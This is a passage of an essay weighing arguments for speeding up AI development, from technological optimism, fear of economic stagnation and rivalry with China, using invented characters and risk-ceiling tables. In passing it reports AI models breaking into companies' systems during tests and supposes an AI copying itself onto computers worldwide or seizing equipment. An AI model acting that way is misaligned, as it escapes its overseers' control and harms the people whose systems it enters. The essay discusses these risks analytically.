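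Anna could object that better diagnosis saves lives as well as money. Suppose getting the next generation of medical AI a year earlier saved 100,000 Americans, an invented and probably generous number. That is about 0.03% of the population, which would raise her limit from 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points.

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the lowest median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 5%. If a one-year delay removed even a twentieth of that risk, the reduction would be worth more to Anna than everything she lost by waiting. So her case for speed still depends on her disbelief in AGI, which the usefulness of her coding assistant doesn't support.

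## Confidence that new technology turns out well

Dina is another invented supporter of rapid AI development. Unlike Anna, she expects AGI, but she isn't worried about it. She points out that people were afraid of trains, electric light and test-tube babies, and that nearly all such inventions made life better. She thinks AI will too, because it is also a technology.

### Andreessen's two essays

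The best-known version of Dina's argument is *Why AI Will Save the World*, which the investor Marc Andreessen published in June 2023 on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He wrote that every important new technology sets off a moral panic and that fear of AI is the latest one. He described AI as mathematics and code that people own and control. He argued that it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He accepted that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence.

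Four months later, Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He declared that more technology can solve any material problem, and that slowing AI down would cost lives, which he called "a form of murder". He named the precautionary principle as an enemy. This is roughly the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good reason to think it safe. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders.

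Andreessen has shown little sign of softening his views. In August 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend opposing strict AI laws. In January 2026 the firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), an interview about the manifesto.

Andreessen and Dina both make three claims without separating them: that technology has been good on average, that people correct its harms in time, and that powerful AI will be safe without special care. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

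### Whether technology has been good on average

New technology has turned out well in the past. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before their fifth birthday, and now fewer than four in a hundred do. Life expectancy worldwide has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to 73. Income per person has also grown enormously. Economic historians put the increase at roughly fifteen-fold since 1820, with little growth before that, though Andreessen exaggerates when he says living standards have risen 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create and everyone else gets the rest.

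Many past fears of new technology look silly now, though the worriers had a point. The Roots of Progress, a blog that favours technological progress, describes a writer who, before any passenger locomotive service existed, hoped that Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. But on the day the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, a locomotive ran over a member of Parliament, who died that evening.

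Dina argues from a good average, which is weak evidence about the worst case. If each of thirty major technologies had carried a 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all thirty would have been 0.98 to the power of 30, or 55%, so a clean record would have been slightly more likely than not. If each had carried a 10% chance, humanity would have had only a 4% chance of surviving. The record is therefore good evidence against a 10% risk per technology but very weak evidence against a 2% risk. Even this overstates the strength of the evidence, because people can only examine the record if humanity has survived.

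Most of the thirty, such as the sewing machine, also couldn't have killed everyone however badly they went. Nuclear weapons and perhaps engineered viruses might have, and their record is short and not very comforting. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge whether a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and he guessed correctly that it was.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI does not belong in a category of its own. It compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies too. That is a serious point about the harm a pause could do. The post also draws a comparison with the hunter-gatherer cultures that farming peoples wiped out, but this can reassure only someone who would accept AI replacing humanity.

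### Safety through use

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, makes the most careful argument that people correct harms in time. He says that aircraft, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safe mainly because many people used them, which revealed faults that engineers fixed in the next version. In his view, laboratory tests mattered less, and stopping to think wasn't what made them safe. He argues that a pause in AI development would mostly interrupt this process. He thinks language models already fit the pattern, since they have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to their safety rules.

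The Irish Times column *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024) made a similar argument. It said that the AI safety movement had died that May and that the real work of making AI safer had begun. The claim that the movement had died was premature, since the head of Anthropic was asking for a worldwide slowdown two years later.

Aviation is Barnett's best example. The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to researchers at MIT. But aviation became safer through laboratory work and pauses as well as use. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke apart over the Mediterranean in early 1954, Britain grounded the fleet. Engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958. More recently,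 US regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people.

Lifts don't fit the argument very well either, because the crucial safety device came before the mass market. People had long used freight hoists and knew that ropes broke. Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York in 1854 by standing on a raised platform while an assistant cut the rope, and he installed his first passenger lift three years later. Anaesthesia is closer to what Barnett describes. Chloroform killed fifteen-year-old Hannah Greener within three months of its introduction into medicine, and doctors learned from deaths like hers how to give it more safely.

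In all of these cases, people survived to learn from the failure. Barnett's method works when the first serious accident is small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb couldn't count on that. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it wouldn't, and they were right. But in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because the bomb's designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. If the physicists had made a similar mistake in calculating whether the atmosphere would ignite, a nuclear explosion would have killed everyone.

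People can also correct a harm much too late. Oil companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923, and several workers who made the additive died the following year. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. By one estimate, Americans alive in 2015 had lost a combined 824 million IQ points to lead from car exhaust.

Governments did better with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two chemists published a warning in 1974, and in 1987 countries signed a treaty to limit the chemicals. Manufacturers switched to substitutes, so people could still have refrigerators. Biologists acted before anyone was hurt. In 1974 they agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the next year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed on safety rules for resuming them. By 1978 researchers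 had bacteria making human insulin, so a short pause evidently doesn't have to end a technology.

Barnett's argument also supports wide use but gives no reason for speed. If engineers need a year of ordinary use to find a model's faults, and companies release a successor every six months, the engineers will always be repairing a model that has already been replaced. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists possible replies. Fast work now might make later progress smoother, or safety research might be most useful just before dangerous AI exists, in which case the best plan could be to get as close to that point as possible and then stop. That plan would require someone to recognise the right moment and get every company to stop.

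Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* proposes a compromise of running more small experiments, instead of pausing, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This keeps the part of Barnett's argument that the examples support. Small experiments don't help much if the dangerous behaviour appears only when the system is powerful or widely used.

Barnett says a one-year delay would clearly be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He doesn't believe a delay would lower it that much, so his disagreement with the safety camp is mostly about facts.

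### Whether powerful AI will be safe by default

One reason to expect safe AI is that companies want customers. A model that cheats its users or ignores their instructions sells badly, which is probably part of why models have become more obedient. Andreessen's argument relies heavily on this market discipline. But buyers punish only the faults they notice and suffer from themselves. Drivers liked leaded petrol because it made their engines run more smoothly, and everyone breathed in the lead.

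A company also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI system killed 1% of Americans, or about 3.4 million people. At $10 million a life, the harm would be $34 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay about 3% of that, so even a rational owner would do too little to prevent the deaths.

Other optimists trust intelligence itself to produce good outcomes. In the a16z essay, Andreessen wrote that smarter people do better at almost everything, including resolving conflicts and understanding other people's perspectives. These are correlations among humans, who have similar bodies and a similar need for company, so they don't show that a very intelligent machine would be very considerate. Chimpanzees have not done especially well living alongside humans, who are more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost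 any final goal.

Today's models give optimists a better reason for confidence than this general argument. Companies train them on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models pick up human ideas about right and wrong and usually act on those ideas. That is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the risk, but not to put it near zero, because a model that behaves well while it is weak has not yet faced the situations that matter most.

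Andreessen's comparison with a toaster is the weakest part of his case. A chess program isn't alive either, and it doesn't want to win in the way a person does, but it still finds the moves that beat its opponent. The danger depends on whether a system chooses actions that bring about some result, and companies now sell AI agents because they do that. Andreessen also undermines the comparison in the same essay by predicting that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world". *AI Safety Technology vs Species Threats*, a post on the blog of the technology investor Elad Gil, is more cautious. It says the view of AI as a tool is probably correct in the short run, but predicts that a threat to the whole species will matter more in the long run.

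Andreessen also complained that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. That was a reasonable complaint in 2023, but since then Anthropic's models have broken into real companies' systems during tests. This shows that software can do serious things nobody wanted without being alive, though it doesn't show that the software secretly wants to harm anyone.

### Nuclear power and slow drug approval

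Many people believe, more simply, that technology is good and regulation is bad. Some strong evidence supports this as a rule of thumb.

Nuclear power is the best example. According to Our World in Data, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, it would cause about one death every four years, while coal plants producing the same electricity would cause about 200 every year. The coal figure comes from older European plants and is too high for modern ones, but nuclear power would still be far safer after correcting for this. Andreessen recalls that President Nixon wanted 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000. The country has never had many more than 100 in operation.

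He blames the precautionary principle, which he says people invented to stop civilian nuclear power. Historians usually trace it to German environmental policy of the early 1970s, much of it about air pollution. Regulation did make reactors slower and more expensive to build, but so did high interest rates and bad project management, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were expected to cost about $14 billion but cost around $35 billion. It is hard to say how much less they would have cost under lighter rules.

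The history of drug approval also supports the rule of thumb. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that new drugs work, and the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, but others would have helped patients. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine on January 13, 2020, and US regulators authorised it on December 18, by which time more than 300,000 Americans had died of Covid. Trials and manufacturing took up most of those months. Some of that time was unavoidable, but researchers could have got answers sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers.

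The standard counterexample involves the same agency. Congress passed the 1962 law after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mainly in Europe. The United States largely avoided the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence.

Reactors and drugs differ from advanced AI in ways that matter for Dina's argument. Chernobyl, about the worst reactor accident so far, didn't come close to ending a country, so it makes sense to compare deaths from nuclear power with those from coal. Nobody can calculate a comparable death rate for a technology whose worst accident would happen only once. A regulator can also withdraw a bad drug, but perhaps not an AI system that has copied itself to computers around the world.

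On the other hand, drug regulators know roughly what to test, but AI regulators often don't. That makes bad AI rules more likely, and Dina is right to worry about them.

Governments made rules for nuclear weapons as well as nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Few supporters of nuclear power wish that governments had controlled weapons less strictly. The important question for AI is whether it will be more like nuclear power or nuclear weapons, and a general belief that regulation is bad doesn't help answer it.

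### Buterin's alternative: speed up defence

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but not his confidence about AI. In November 2023 he published *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to the manifesto. He argued that later technology often fixes the problems that earlier technology caused, but only when people make an effort. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments signed a treaty. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* summarised the essay as arguing that technology is often great for humanity, but AI could be an exception. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin on its podcast, both people who wanted to speed up AI and people who feared it praised the essay.

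Buterin calls his approach d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, and that don't require handing power to a central authority. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines a pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean most indoor air, pocket testers detect the virus in a breath, and laboratories can make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak fades in two months without lockdowns.

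Buterin thinks each part of the approach needs the others. If attack is easier than defence, spreading power leaves everyone in constant danger until somebody offers protection and stays in charge for good. If a central authority runs the defence, that authority can become the threat. If people try to stop progress altogether, whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants, though, that restraint can work for a while, and cites the limits on nuclear weapons.

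The criticism he found most compelling was that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the world can't build all these defences first, so it also has to slow down the dangerous work. He accepted this in *d/acc* and proposed legal liability for people who use or build AI that does damage. He also suggested holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

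If that proved too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so no country could exempt its own army. He admits that both measures only buy time, since AI that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

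*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that the plan depends on builders choosing defensive technology for generations, even when financial incentives favour other technology. Barnett expects most of AI's benefits to come from general-purpose agents that can replace human workers, and thinks that what makes them useful also makes them dangerous. He argues that better medical AI alone wouldn't be enough, just as more medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced MRI scanners, which depended on other industries such as the large-scale production of liquid helium. This is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to get AI's whole benefit from safe, specialised tools, but it applies much less to air filters and secure software, which are worth having whatever happens with AGI.

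By 2026 Buterin had moved further from the accelerationists. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that in February he contrasted "choosing a positive direction" with "undifferentiated acceleration". Frances's *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026) reported that on November 8 he defended a slower build-up of data centres. He expected the delay to be short, because better algorithms would let today's data centres do within four years what bigger ones could do in two. He argued that the world could use that time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological threats. Because science depends on much besides AI, he said, a one-year delay in AI would set research back by much less than a year.

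The first of these reasons also limits what he would gain from slower construction. If algorithms make up for missing data centres so quickly, he would gain two years at most. But he has shown that a person can be optimistic about technology in general and still want the riskiest part of it to go more slowly.

### What happens if Dina is wrong

Like Carla's belief about timing, Dina's faith in technology lowers her estimate of the catastrophe probability but doesn't raise her risk ceiling.

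To use invented numbers, suppose she scores success now at 100 and success after a five-year delay at 97, and believes the delay would halve the risk. Going ahead is then better for her as long as the risk is below about 5.8%. She puts the risk at 1% if the history of technology is a good guide to AI and at 25% if it isn't, so her decision depends on how sure she is that it is a good guide.

| How sure Dina is that history is a good guide | Catastrophe probability | Value of going ahead now | Value of waiting five years |
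|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| 95% | 2.2% | 97.8 | 95.9 |
| 80% | 5.8% | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| 60% | 10.6% | 89.4 | 91.9 |

She is indifferent between going ahead and waiting if she thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out as well as electricity did. At 75% she should prefer to wait, even though she thinks a good outcome is likely. Her risk ceiling of 5.8% falls between the medians of 5% and 10% that Grace and colleagues got from AI researchers.

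## Fear of economic stagnation and decline

Emil thinks AI could go very badly, but he expects the world to go badly without it too, because growth is slowing, populations are ageing, and nuclear weapons and engineered viruses will remain threats. He would therefore take a large risk on AI, as a heart patient might agree to a dangerous operation because going without it is also dangerous.

The comparison with surgery comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Bostrom argues that developing AI and doing without it are both risky, and that the dangers of doing without it will probably grow. If that is right, Emil should score a future without AGI lower than most people do. This raises his risk ceiling, so he can favour speed without believing that AI is safe.

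The investor Peter Thiel has made this argument for years. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said people should keep trying with AI because the alternative was stagnation. But he compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s and guessed that it might add only about 1% a year to output for 10 or 15 years. Tyler Cowen, whose 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* popularised the worry, wrote in February 2025 that he expected AI to raise annual growth by only about half a percentage point, because hospitals, schools and governments change slowly.

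President Trump and his Treasury secretary expect AI to do for growth what the internet did under President Clinton, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says his Fed pick and AI will deliver 1990s-like boom* (2026). Many economists doubt it, partly because the 1990s boom came with budget surpluses and open trade.

### The evidence for a slowdown

American workers' output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year after that, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Output per hour doubles in about 30 years at 2.3% growth, compared with 44 years at 1.6%.

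One explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one contributes to it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry kept up that pace for decades, but by the 2010s doing so took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had therefore fallen by about 6.8% a year. The economists also found declines in farming and medicine. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

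That was possible while populations grew and more countries trained scientists. In a 2022 paper, *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones asked what happens when the population shrinks instead. His central equation is roughly

growth rate of ideas = α × N ÷ A^β.

A is the stock of ideas, which sets living standards. N is the number of people, and α is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and is zero if they don't get harder to find.

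If the population shrinks by 1% a year forever, all future research adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's rate. Suppose ideas now grow by 2% a year. If they don't get harder to find, that research eventually makes people about 7.4 times as rich as today, and then growth stops. If they do get harder to find, with β at 3, close to what Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy, people end up only 1.9 times as rich. Most of the slowdown comes early. After 50 years, incomes are about 50% higher than today and are growing by less than 0.4% a year.

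With a constant population, growth also slows, but living standards keep rising without limit. So it matters whether the world's population will shrink or level off, and recent data suggest that it will shrink. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports on a study by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who put world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 children per woman and estimate that a stable population needs about 2.20. The gap is smaller than the measurement error, but fertility has been falling almost everywhere, including in countries that aren't rich. The rate was 1.51 in Mexico in 2025, 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand. At Mexico's rate, each generation is about 72% as large as the one before, a decline of roughly 1.1% a year.

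Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, nearly three decades earlier than the United Nations projects. Even on their forecast, the population decline Jones describes is thirty years away. In the meantime, countries could also put a larger share of their people into research, as China has done.

American productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics had put the recent figure at 2.0% until March 2026, when it found that people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. The faster growth makes it harder for Emil to treat decline as certain, although seven years that include a pandemic don't prove that the slowdown is over.

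### The dangerous period between poverty and safety

Emil also fears that a world that stops growing will eventually destroy itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later started an AI investment fund, developed this argument in a 2020 paper. He summed it up in *The Risks of Stagnation*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He and the economist Philip Trammell rebuilt the 2020 paper's model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024).

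They start with a hazard rate, the chance per year that people cause a catastrophe that ends civilisation. In the simplest version, this rate depends only on the world's level of technology. The total risk then depends on the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time humanity spends there, added up over all levels. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year. If that takes 100 years, the risk is about 18%. At double the speed, it takes 50 years and the risk is about 9.5%.

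If the world stops advancing at some level of technology, it faces the risks of that level forever. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, and it keeps rising towards certainty. Returning to an earlier level of technology doesn't help much. If a disaster set the world back to 1924, people might be safer for a while, but they would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

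Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that advanced technology can eventually become safer because people will give up more for safety as they get richer. A poor society has urgent uses for its money. In a rich one, another dollar of consumption adds little, and people have more to lose in a catastrophe. They might therefore pay for pandemic detection or ban a dangerous but profitable process. The hazard rises while people are too poor to care much about safety and falls once they are rich enough, which Aschenbrenner called passing through a "time of perils". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth can increase the danger each year but shorten the dangerous period.

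In the model, the hazard falls fast enough for survival to be possible only under two conditions. First, safety measures must be able to keep up with new dangers, so that a society that held its consumption steady and spent all its new wealth on safety would become safer. Second, risk aversion, written γ, must be above 1. γ measures how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer. When it is above 1, doubling people's consumption reduces the value of another dollar to them by more than half. Many economists estimate that γ is above 1, so this assumption is reasonable.

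In a simulation with γ = 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present hazard of 0.1%, the hazard peaks in about 25 years and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. If technology jumped ahead by ten years today, that chance would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points.

This is a small reward for taking a risk with AI. If AI caused the ten-year jump, an added 1.1% chance of catastrophe from AI would cancel the whole gain in safety. If AI instead removed every other danger at once and for good, the chance of survival would rise from 65% to 100%, and the highest acceptable risk from AI would be 35%. Even that limit is too high, because the 35% covers all dangers that people create, including AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was about one in six, and that the chance of one caused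 by AI was about one in ten. If he is right, more than half of the danger that Emil wants AI to remove would come from AI itself.

### What the growth model assumes about AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies when all technology speeds up together. AI companies are speeding up AI, which might make it easier to engineer a virus years before anyone has built better defences. This is why Buterin wants to speed up defensive technology in particular.

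The result also depends on where the danger comes from. A stockpile of nuclear weapons is dangerous for as long as it exists, so getting through the nuclear age quickly reduces the total risk. But building a superintelligence may be more like a single dangerous experiment. In Charles Jones's models of risky research, each new discovery carries a fixed chance of disaster. Doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and the only way to avoid it is not to do them. If running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence, speed can increase the risk.

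Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can reverse this. A sensible government spends more on safety when more experiments are under way, and some measures, such as testing wastewater for new viruses, protect against all of the experiments at once. Other measures, such as protective equipment in a laboratory, protect only against the experiments done there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model gives too much weight to measures that protect against all experiments.

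*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the objection that speeding through a dangerous period fails if the peak risk is high enough, as it might be with AGI. Within the simple model this is wrong, because a higher peak is a stronger reason to get through it quickly. The objection works only if waiting would lower the peak, which it might with AI because alignment researchers could use the time.

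Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Damon Binder in which waiting exposes people to the world's other dangers for longer but also gives them time to make superintelligence safer. They should wait until another year of safety work would reduce risk by less than the other dangers add. If those dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of catastrophe from superintelligence by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is even lower than the 0.15 points that Anna's tools could justify. So the argument from other dangers supports hurrying only if safety research is making almost no progress, or if those dangers pose a risk much greater than 0.1% a year.

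The assumption about policy is the weakest part of the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments weigh safety against consumption correctly, although not that they care much about the distant future. In one of their examples, safety policy instead improves on a fixed timetable regardless of technology, and faster growth can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI may be closer to this example than to the ideal, since legislatures don't pass laws faster when companies release models faster. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, Carl Shulman pointed out that countries afraid of conquest will pay for dangerous technology however rich they are.

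The philosopher David Thorstad had a different objection to the 2020 version. According to a summary of his paper, he thought it was the best argument that the danger will pass, but objected that it tied risk to consumption, when technology probably creates the worst risks. The 2024 version addresses this objection by making risk depend on technology.

Some readers draw stronger conclusions than the model supports. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the December 2025 version, told executives that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote in that version that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may be high, but also, in a passage 2PM quotes, that it may be finite, so growth can be too fast. In 2024 they had warned that their work was not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and named Andreessen's manifesto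 as a possible example of that mistake. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because rich societies regulate strictly.

*Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees that standing still is dangerous, but says that people who accept this can reasonably disagree about whether to speed AI up, favour safer technologies or stop.

### Whether AI is the cure

So far, AI has had little measurable effect on US output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated that building data centres had given the level of GDP a one-off increase of only about 0.3%. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and related equipment, but Americans import most of the equipment, and GDP counts only what they produce at home. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the extra spending, which had reached 1.3%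 of GDP, including about one percentage point spent on imports. Adding the accompanying stock market boom, which made people feel richer and spend more, raised the estimate to 0.6%.

The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that some economists credited AI investment with 92% of American growth in 2025 and others with 39%, while Goldman Sachs put its contribution at "basically zero". Much of the disagreement is about how to count imported chips.

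What people do with AI matters much more to Emil than what companies spend on building it. If AI makes workers more productive, output per hour should rise. Furman thinks this gain is beginning to appear, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and left them out of his estimate.

In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), Fortune reported a more optimistic view, that firms are entering a "harvest phase". On this view, they have already done much of the kind of reorganising that once delayed the gains from electricity. But output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about the average since 2019, so any liftoff in 2025 hasn't continued.

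Four Federal Reserve economists also found that AI has had only small effects on productivity so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). They concluded that the recent improvement probably reflects causes older than generative AI, though they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. This weakens Emil's case because it suggests both that AI contributed little to the improvement and that the economy can improve without it.

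The best argument that AI could end economic stagnation depends on AI that can do research. In Jones's equation, N is the number of people because, until recently, only people could have ideas. If AI can have them too, companies can add researchers by building more computers, and shrinking families matter less. Carollo and colleagues already see AI speeding up research, and cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

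*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) works out what might follow if AI could do every job. Today, more machines don't help much without people to run them, so human labour limits growth. Once machines can replace people completely, output could grow almost as fast as the world's computing hardware, which Growiec and Prettner estimate grows by 20% to 30% a year. At 25%, the economy would double about every three years. Shortages of electricity or limits to how small chips can get might slow this, though Growiec and Prettner think enough investment could overcome some of these obstacles. Growth would also be far slower if even a few essential jobs still needed people.

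So Emil can't have the spectacular cure for stagnation without AGI and its dangers. Growiec and Prettner themselves conclude that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies spending heavily on safety, and that it may be better not to build such AI if the danger can't be removed.

If Emil only wants to reverse the slowdown, he has a much safer option. Cowen's half a percentage point would restore most of the 0.7 points that American productivity growth lost after 2007. Firms might achieve that by making better use of AI that is well short of human level, so they have little reason to race towards AGI.

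### Whether a stagnant world could recover

Stagnation is slow, and people living through it can try to reverse it. If output per hour grows by 1.5% a year for fifty years instead of 2.3%, people end up about a third poorer than they would have been, but still twice as rich as today. They can also change their minds about AI at any point, which would be impossible after an extinction.

People on Emil's side reply that a society can lose the ability to recover. The economist Benjamin Friedman argues that people become more tolerant and more attached to democracy when their incomes rise, and turn on each other when growth stops. Practical skills can disappear too. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Ancient Rome had about a million inhabitants at its height and perhaps a few tens of thousands for much of the Middle Ages, and didn't reach a million again until the 1930s. In Charles Jones's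 model, a society that waits too long to respond to falling birth rates can get stuck with flat living standards and a shrinking population, even if it then does everything right.

But these losses usually take a long time. Japan has had slow growth since the early 1990s and a falling population since about 2010, and it is still a peaceful democracy with one of the highest life expectancies in the world. A ten-year delay to AGI that began now would end about twenty years before the world's population peaks, even on Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's early estimate of the peak. Civilisation seems very unlikely to lose its ability to recover during such a delay.

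Emil's best reply is that a temporary delay may last longer than intended. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise, and no president ordered an end to the ban until 2025, although engineers had worked out how to make quieter aircraft long before then. An AI pause could last in the same way, especially if an older and more cautious population got used to it.

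### How much risk a bad alternative can justify

Suppose Emil scores success with AI at 100, a number invented for illustration. The most risk he can justify depends on what he expects without AGI and on whether AI would really cure economic stagnation and decline.

| Without AGI | Value of that future | Value of success with AI | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at about its recent pace | 90 | 100 | 10% |
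| Growth fades away | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Equal chance of either | 75 | 100 | 25% |
| Growth fades away, and AI only slows the decline | 60 | 66 | 9% |

If Emil is sure that the economy will otherwise stagnate and that AI would prevent this, he can accept four times as much risk as someone who expects growth to continue. But his pessimism justifies little extra risk if AI would only slow the decline, because success would then not be much better than the alternative.

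These ceilings compare AGI now with no AGI ever. Suppose the choice is instead between going ahead with a 20% probability of catastrophe and waiting ten years to reduce it to 15%. Emil scores a success ten years late at 98 if the economy grows in the meantime and at 96 if it stagnates. Going ahead is worth 80 to him, while waiting is worth 83.3 with growth and 81.6 with stagnation, so he should wait in both cases. His ceiling for going ahead now is 16.7% with growth and 18.4% with stagnation. His fear of stagnation is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban but gives him very little extra reason to oppose a delay.

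Waiting is less attractive if the delay might become permanent. In the stagnating world, a 10% chance of a permanent delay lowers the value of waiting to 0.9 × 81.6 + 0.1 × 60, or 79.4, so Emil should go ahead. The chance at which he should switch is about 7%. If ten years of safety work cut the probability of catastrophe to 10% instead of 15%, he should keep waiting unless the chance of a permanent delay was above 24%. A pause with a fixed end date should therefore worry him much less than one that lasts until a vote ends it.

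## Rivalry between states

Fiona, another invented supporter, would gladly wait ten years for AGI if everyone else waited too. But she is American, and she thinks China will build it if American companies don't. She wants those companies to go as fast as they can, and would want this even if AI did nothing for her work or for economic growth.

Her argument has four premises:

- **Inevitability:** somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever one country decides.
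- **Decisive advantage:** whoever gets there first gains military and economic power that others can't win back.
- **A worse rival:** the world would be much worse off if China's government had that power than if America's did.
- **Speed:** how fast American companies go now decides who gets there first.

Her argument depends on all four claims. If countries could agree to stop, for example, none would have to win, and if coming second were only a disadvantage, it might be worth accepting for the sake of safety. A patriotic engineer in Beijing could make the same argument with the countries swapped, and then each would be hurrying because of the other.

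### From Aschenbrenner to the White House

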